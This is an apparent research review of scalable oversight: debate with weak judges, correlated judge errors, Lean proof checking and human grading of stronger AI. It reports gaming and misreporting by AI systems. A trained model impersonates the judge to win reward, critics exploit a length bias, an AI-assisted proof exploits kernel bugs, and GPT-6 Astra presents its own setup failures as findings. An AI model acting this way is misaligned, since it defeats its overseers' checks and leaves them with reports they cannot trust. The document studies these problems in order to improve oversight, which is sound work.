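In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge sees both the problem and the proposed solution. One copy of the stronger model solves the problem, and another says whether it agrees and why. In the consultancy version, only the solver speaks. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples. The score is the average of how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

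| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
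| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped across the widest gap, 50 points between the two Gemini models, but failed across a gap of under 9 points between the gpt-oss models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In both failures, the critic had almost no advantage at this, even though it was better at solving the problems.

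The judges also behaved differently. In a sample of correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited had nearly always worked through the solution themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 per cent after a critic had spoken, when it summarised what the critic said instead of checking it. With only five pairs of models, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two explanations from each other or from general ability. The Qwen gain also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

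The first condition matches the theory, where an honest debater must be able to find the flaw or at least show that one is likely. In the theorems, debate helps because a long exchange narrows a dispute to one small step that the judge can check, but in this experiment the critic's opening statement produced the whole gain and further rebuttals changed almost nothing. The experiment therefore supports asking for a second opinion more than it supports the protocol behind the theorems.

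Incorrect answer keys can distort studies like this, because a judge that spots a real error can be marked wrong. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong and that the project abandoned three well-known datasets because of poor answers.

### Training against a weak judge

A judge model that scores ordinary answers reliably may fail when another model is trained on its scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, this training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the judge misses some kinds of error, the model may learn to exploit that instead of getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

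In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged and wasn't given the answers. The judge solves 67 per cent of the test problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the debate version, the same model played both the solver and a critic, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

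Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while its verdicts became less reliable. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. The model had learned to add comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, and about 90 per cent of its answers contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

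Both versions therefore produced a solver better than its judge, which is encouraging. But training also progressed more slowly in the debate runs, partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three-quarters to keep training stable. Slower learning could itself delay reward hacking, so the critic may not account for all of the delay.

The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this is likely to happen by default unless designers restrict the players. They contrast their results with concurrent experiments in which solutions improved but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

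In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to classify the solutions accurately. Persuading a weak judge of the correct verdict was therefore harder than identifying it, which counts against the assumption that honesty gives a debater a large advantage.

The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker judge scored each pair. The group simulated training the solver by choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions, and training the critic by choosing the most damaging of several critiques. On programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. But choosing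 the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference compared with using ordinary ones.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that it is essential to train the critic alongside the solver, because their own trials with critics that didn't learn did no better than trials with no critic. The difference may be due to the amount of optimisation pressure. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions is mild optimisation, and an ordinary critic may be enough until a solver has learned to get past it.

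### People and language models judging the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared 507 people with eight language models as judges of debates on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The table shows how often people, and models without assigned beliefs, were right.

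| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who faced a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

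The contrast is weaker than the title suggests. Most of the models already knew the answers, so a debate could do more to mislead them than to inform them. People in the debate group began below 50 per cent, partly because Carro and colleagues recruited about half of them for holding a false belief about the topic. Guessing would have raised their score to 50 per cent. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers from 92 people, which is not clearly better than chance.

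Carro and colleagues also instructed some of the models to hold false beliefs, so that they would have something to unlearn. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13 to 8 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. A model that stayed wrong may just have been following its instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how it would treat a sincere mistake.

Combining judges helped people more than it helped language models. Voting weighted by confidence raised people's accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, while discussing the debate as a group did not improve it. Increasing panels of language models from three judges to seven made no significant difference. In panels made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion caused judges in the minority to give up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In panels of different models, they gave up incorrect answers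 more often.

### Errors that judges share

A larger panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If k judges are equally reliable and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, they provide about as much information as k/(1 + (k−1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine language models, making the panel equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

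Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21, which means ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors the judges share.

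Choosing a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the two tended to make the same mistakes. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at a higher reasoning setting. Some of these errors may be cases where the human raters disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

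Errors that a judge shares with the model it judges are more serious for oversight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. For example, if a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and marks an answer correct only if it matches its own, a model that answers all 100 correctly will score 70.

- A stronger model gets 90 right, including those 70. The judge marks the other 20 wrong. If the model shares the judge's mistake on 5 of its 10 errors, it scores 75 instead of 90.
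- A weaker model gets 50 right, all of them among the judge's 70. If it also shares 15 of the judge's 30 mistakes, it scores 65 instead of 50.

The judge's scores shrink a 40-point difference to 10 points. Training on these scores would reward a strong model for copying the judge's mistakes and penalise it for correcting them. A judge can avoid this only by checking the argument instead of comparing answers, and the theorems on provers and verifiers depend on that ability. Debate is also less useful if the critic shares the error, because then nobody points it out.

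### Gradual decline or sudden failure

*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them. As the writers got stronger, the checkers accepted almost all of their correct solutions but were worse at detecting the incorrect ones. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, whereas a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to carry it through consistently, so its solution looks sound.

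This is a trend across models, not a cutoff at a particular gap. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the judge without a critic also became less reliable gradually. Engels and colleagues' curves can't show whether there is a cutoff, because the Elo formula makes the odds of success change smoothly with the difference in ratings.

The theorems on proof-based players have sharp thresholds because a FairBot cooperates only if it finds a complete proof. A judge always has to give a verdict, and it can be right by luck or from partial understanding. Each question may still have a threshold of judge strength below which the judge can't follow the argument. Many sudden failures would look like a smooth decline when averaged over hundreds of questions of varying difficulty. The average is therefore little reason for confidence about the hardest questions, where an overseer most needs help.

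Training can also turn a small weakness into a general failure, because a model that finds one trick that works on many questions will use it everywhere. Impersonation spread this way in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

### A stronger judge or a better protocol

Kenton and colleagues came closest to comparing the two. They weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Debate was much less reliable with this judge than with the normal one. Letting the solver answer the critic brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, although the same extra turn had brought no benefit with the normal judge. A better protocol can therefore replace some of the judge's thinking, at least in mathematics, though in the exchanges that produced this gain the critic often bluffed and the solver replied in capital letters.

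The best protocol may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3 per cent for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for two stronger ones. The experiment with a second pair of models couldn't test this pattern because the judges' ability varied too little.

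Giving the other participants more computing power has had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant on the programming problems, but this was less useful than a critic. Arcadia Alignment gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as a debate would have used. Debate did better on programming and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on formal proofs. None of these experiments compared giving the same extra computing power to the judge with giving it to the protocol, so they don't show which use is better.

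## Observations of checkers and evaluators facing stronger AI in 2026

Outside experiments, weak checkers judged a great deal of work by stronger AI systems in 2026. They did best in mathematics, where a small program can check every step of a proof it could never have found. Where no such program exists, people graded the work by hand, which became harder as AI systems improved.

### How Lean's kernel checks a proof

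The kernel of the proof assistant Lean takes a statement and a complete proof, and decides whether the proof is valid by checking each step against fixed rules. One rule, for example, is that a proof of A and a proof of "if A, then B" together prove B. To apply it, the kernel only has to confirm that the two As match. Because the proof is already complete, the kernel never has to search for the next step.

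Checking is also fast. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. The user still has to accept those axioms, just as the PA supervisor has to accept ZFC's axioms to rely on a ZFC proof. The user also has to check that the author added no axioms and never used "sorry", a keyword that lets an author skip a step. A statement may still be true after the kernel rejects a proof of it, because another proof may work.

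### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem sorts all of them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), they announced its completion in 1983, but a gap in the proof was not filled until 2004 and took another 1,221 pages.

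In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a proof of the Enormous Theorem that Lean had checked completely. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Reading all of it at one line a second, without a break, would take more than 16 months.

The work exposed many small errors and 34 notable problems in the published proof. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that a key step in John Walter's 1986 proof of this theorem fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the argument with a new theorem.

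The kernel, a program that contains no group theory, helped expose an error that had stood for 40 years. It could only reject attempts to prove the false step, so the agents and mathematicians had to work out what was wrong.

People still have to check that the formal theorem contains the right list. If the list included "any other finite simple group", the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept it.

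### What the formal statement means

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two numbers computed from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. If the table has rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, too, the two formulas differ only in the signs of their terms.

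Computing the determinant of a 30-by-30 table takes roughly 810,000 additions and multiplications, while a well-known formula for the permanent takes about 970 billion, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026). VP ≠ VNP means that no method can compute the permanent in a number of operations bounded by a fixed power of the table's size.

凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof has 73,000 lines of Lean code and OpenAI's has 440,000. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip nearly all of this and read just the formal statement and the definitions it uses, as with the Lean work on open-source games. Two days after Anthropic released its proof, Naru News reported that only AI systems had compared the formal statement with Valiant's conjecture.

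The comparison takes some expertise. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, for example, plus and minus signs make no difference, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute in every kind of arithmetic would therefore be false. The kernel protects users from this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof, but not from proving a true statement that means less than they think.

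In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a faulty Lean version of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 gives 0. Karazoupis required only that the sum of two primes minus the target be 0, rather than that the sum equal the target. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every even target from 6 up, including 20. The proof passed all six kernel checks, but 3 + 3 equaled only one of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis tested.

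The paper that accompanies a Lean proof may contain errors even if the formal statement is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, and reports that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but mathematicians who want to reuse the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

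Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, even with an oracle for the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, so programs may still do well on ordinary papers.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, argues that AI-written Lean code is important evidence, but only after someone has run certain tests on it. Nobody had yet run these tests systematically for OpenAI's papers.

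### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can have bugs, and AI systems are good at finding them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check part of a certain kind of definition.

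According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker that should have caught the problem. That version had an unrelated bug that made it accept exactly the expression the kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it copied that part of the kernel's design.

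Two unrelated bugs would rarely both affect an honest proof, but a system that searches for anything both checkers will accept may find a case where both bugs apply. This resembles the training runs in which a model learned to exploit its judge, except that Lean's developers could find and remove the exact fault.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and proved it consistent. The proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, since by Gödel's second theorem Lean can't establish its own consistency without a further assumption. The official kernel checked this proof, so a stronger system improved the weak checker without anyone having to trust that system. Users still have to trust the software that runs con-leche. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming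 language and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

### Work that people have to grade

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on new tasks with checkable answers rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, and were doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued for another year, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Someone would have to design these tasks and measure or estimate how long people need for them.

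A 50 per cent horizon also provides little information about rare failures, which may matter most to an overseer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon for 99 per cent success would require many more tasks and that faulty tasks could easily distort the result. It adds that agents score substantially lower when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

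METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met this standard on any task. Hand grading also separated two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

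Some errors are hard to see in the finished work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. It set the models' output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which someone who read only the conclusions might have believed.

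Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch couldn't have relied on them alone for grading. But Epoch's staff were better at these jobs than the models, so their success as graders is weak evidence about how well people can judge work they couldn't do themselves.

Some tests use human judgement as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, and kept 92 pairs for which they were confident about which was better. Other researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fable 5 may well have worse judgement than the researchers, but such a test would also underrate a model with better judgement, just as judge models underrate models stronger than themselves.

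### Whether separate checks fail together

Societies usually rely on several checks to control experts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses central banks as an example. They publish the minutes of their meetings, their officials testify before legislatures, and politicians can appoint new leaders. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators can still question officials or replace the leadership, so one weak check needn't weaken the others.

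Rost argues that these checks stop being independent when the overseer is far less capable than the party it oversees. Legislators who couldn't follow the minutes couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one and wouldn't know when to replace anyone. Extra checks would then add little, as with the panels of language models whose members made the same mistakes. The same inability would undermine two broader requirements of political theory, that citizens can understand the reasons for decisions and can contest those decisions.

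However, Rost's conclusion that the usual checks fail under a radical capability gap is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap radical when the overseer can no longer evaluate the other party well enough to sustain those checks. Whether AI systems will create such a gap in a particular field is an empirical question that Rost's analysis of a hypothetical superintelligent authority doesn't answer.

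A related objection is that standards taken from democratic theory would condemn any superhuman authority. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and algorithmic sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they suit a superhuman one.

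Lean is a partial counterexample to Rost's argument. The kernel is far less capable than the systems that write the proofs, yet apart from bugs, its verdicts don't become less reliable as those systems improve. Comparing the formal statement with what people meant does require understanding, and extra kernels don't help with that. They protect against bugs in any one kernel, but all of them accepted Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. Rost's suggestions include limiting a superintelligent system to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check each other.

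Checks can also depend on the same source of information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't fully recheck them. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group with the same access might have reached different conclusions.

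### Errors that nobody has counted

These cases are not a random sample. AI companies choose which proofs to publish, and people formalise only theorems they can state precisely. METR and Epoch AI chose tasks whose results their staff could grade. Work that nobody knows how to judge is therefore mostly missing.

Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have been retracted because of a sign error. All three were among the roughly 400 without Lean code, so less than 1 per cent of that group has been retracted. The true error rate could be much higher, depending on how many of the papers anyone has read closely, because an error is counted only once someone finds it. For example, a count made before 2026 would have missed the false step in Walter's proof.

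The Collatz disproof attracted attention partly because most mathematicians believe the conjecture is true. If someone had used the same bug to prove a plausible theorem, fewer people would have been suspicious.

Two independent reviews of the same work can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose each review finds 20 errors, and 10 of them are the same. The second review found half of the first one's errors, so if it also found half of all errors, there are about 40 in total. Together the reviews found 30, so about 10 remain. But the true number is higher if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when some of the work is too difficult for both.
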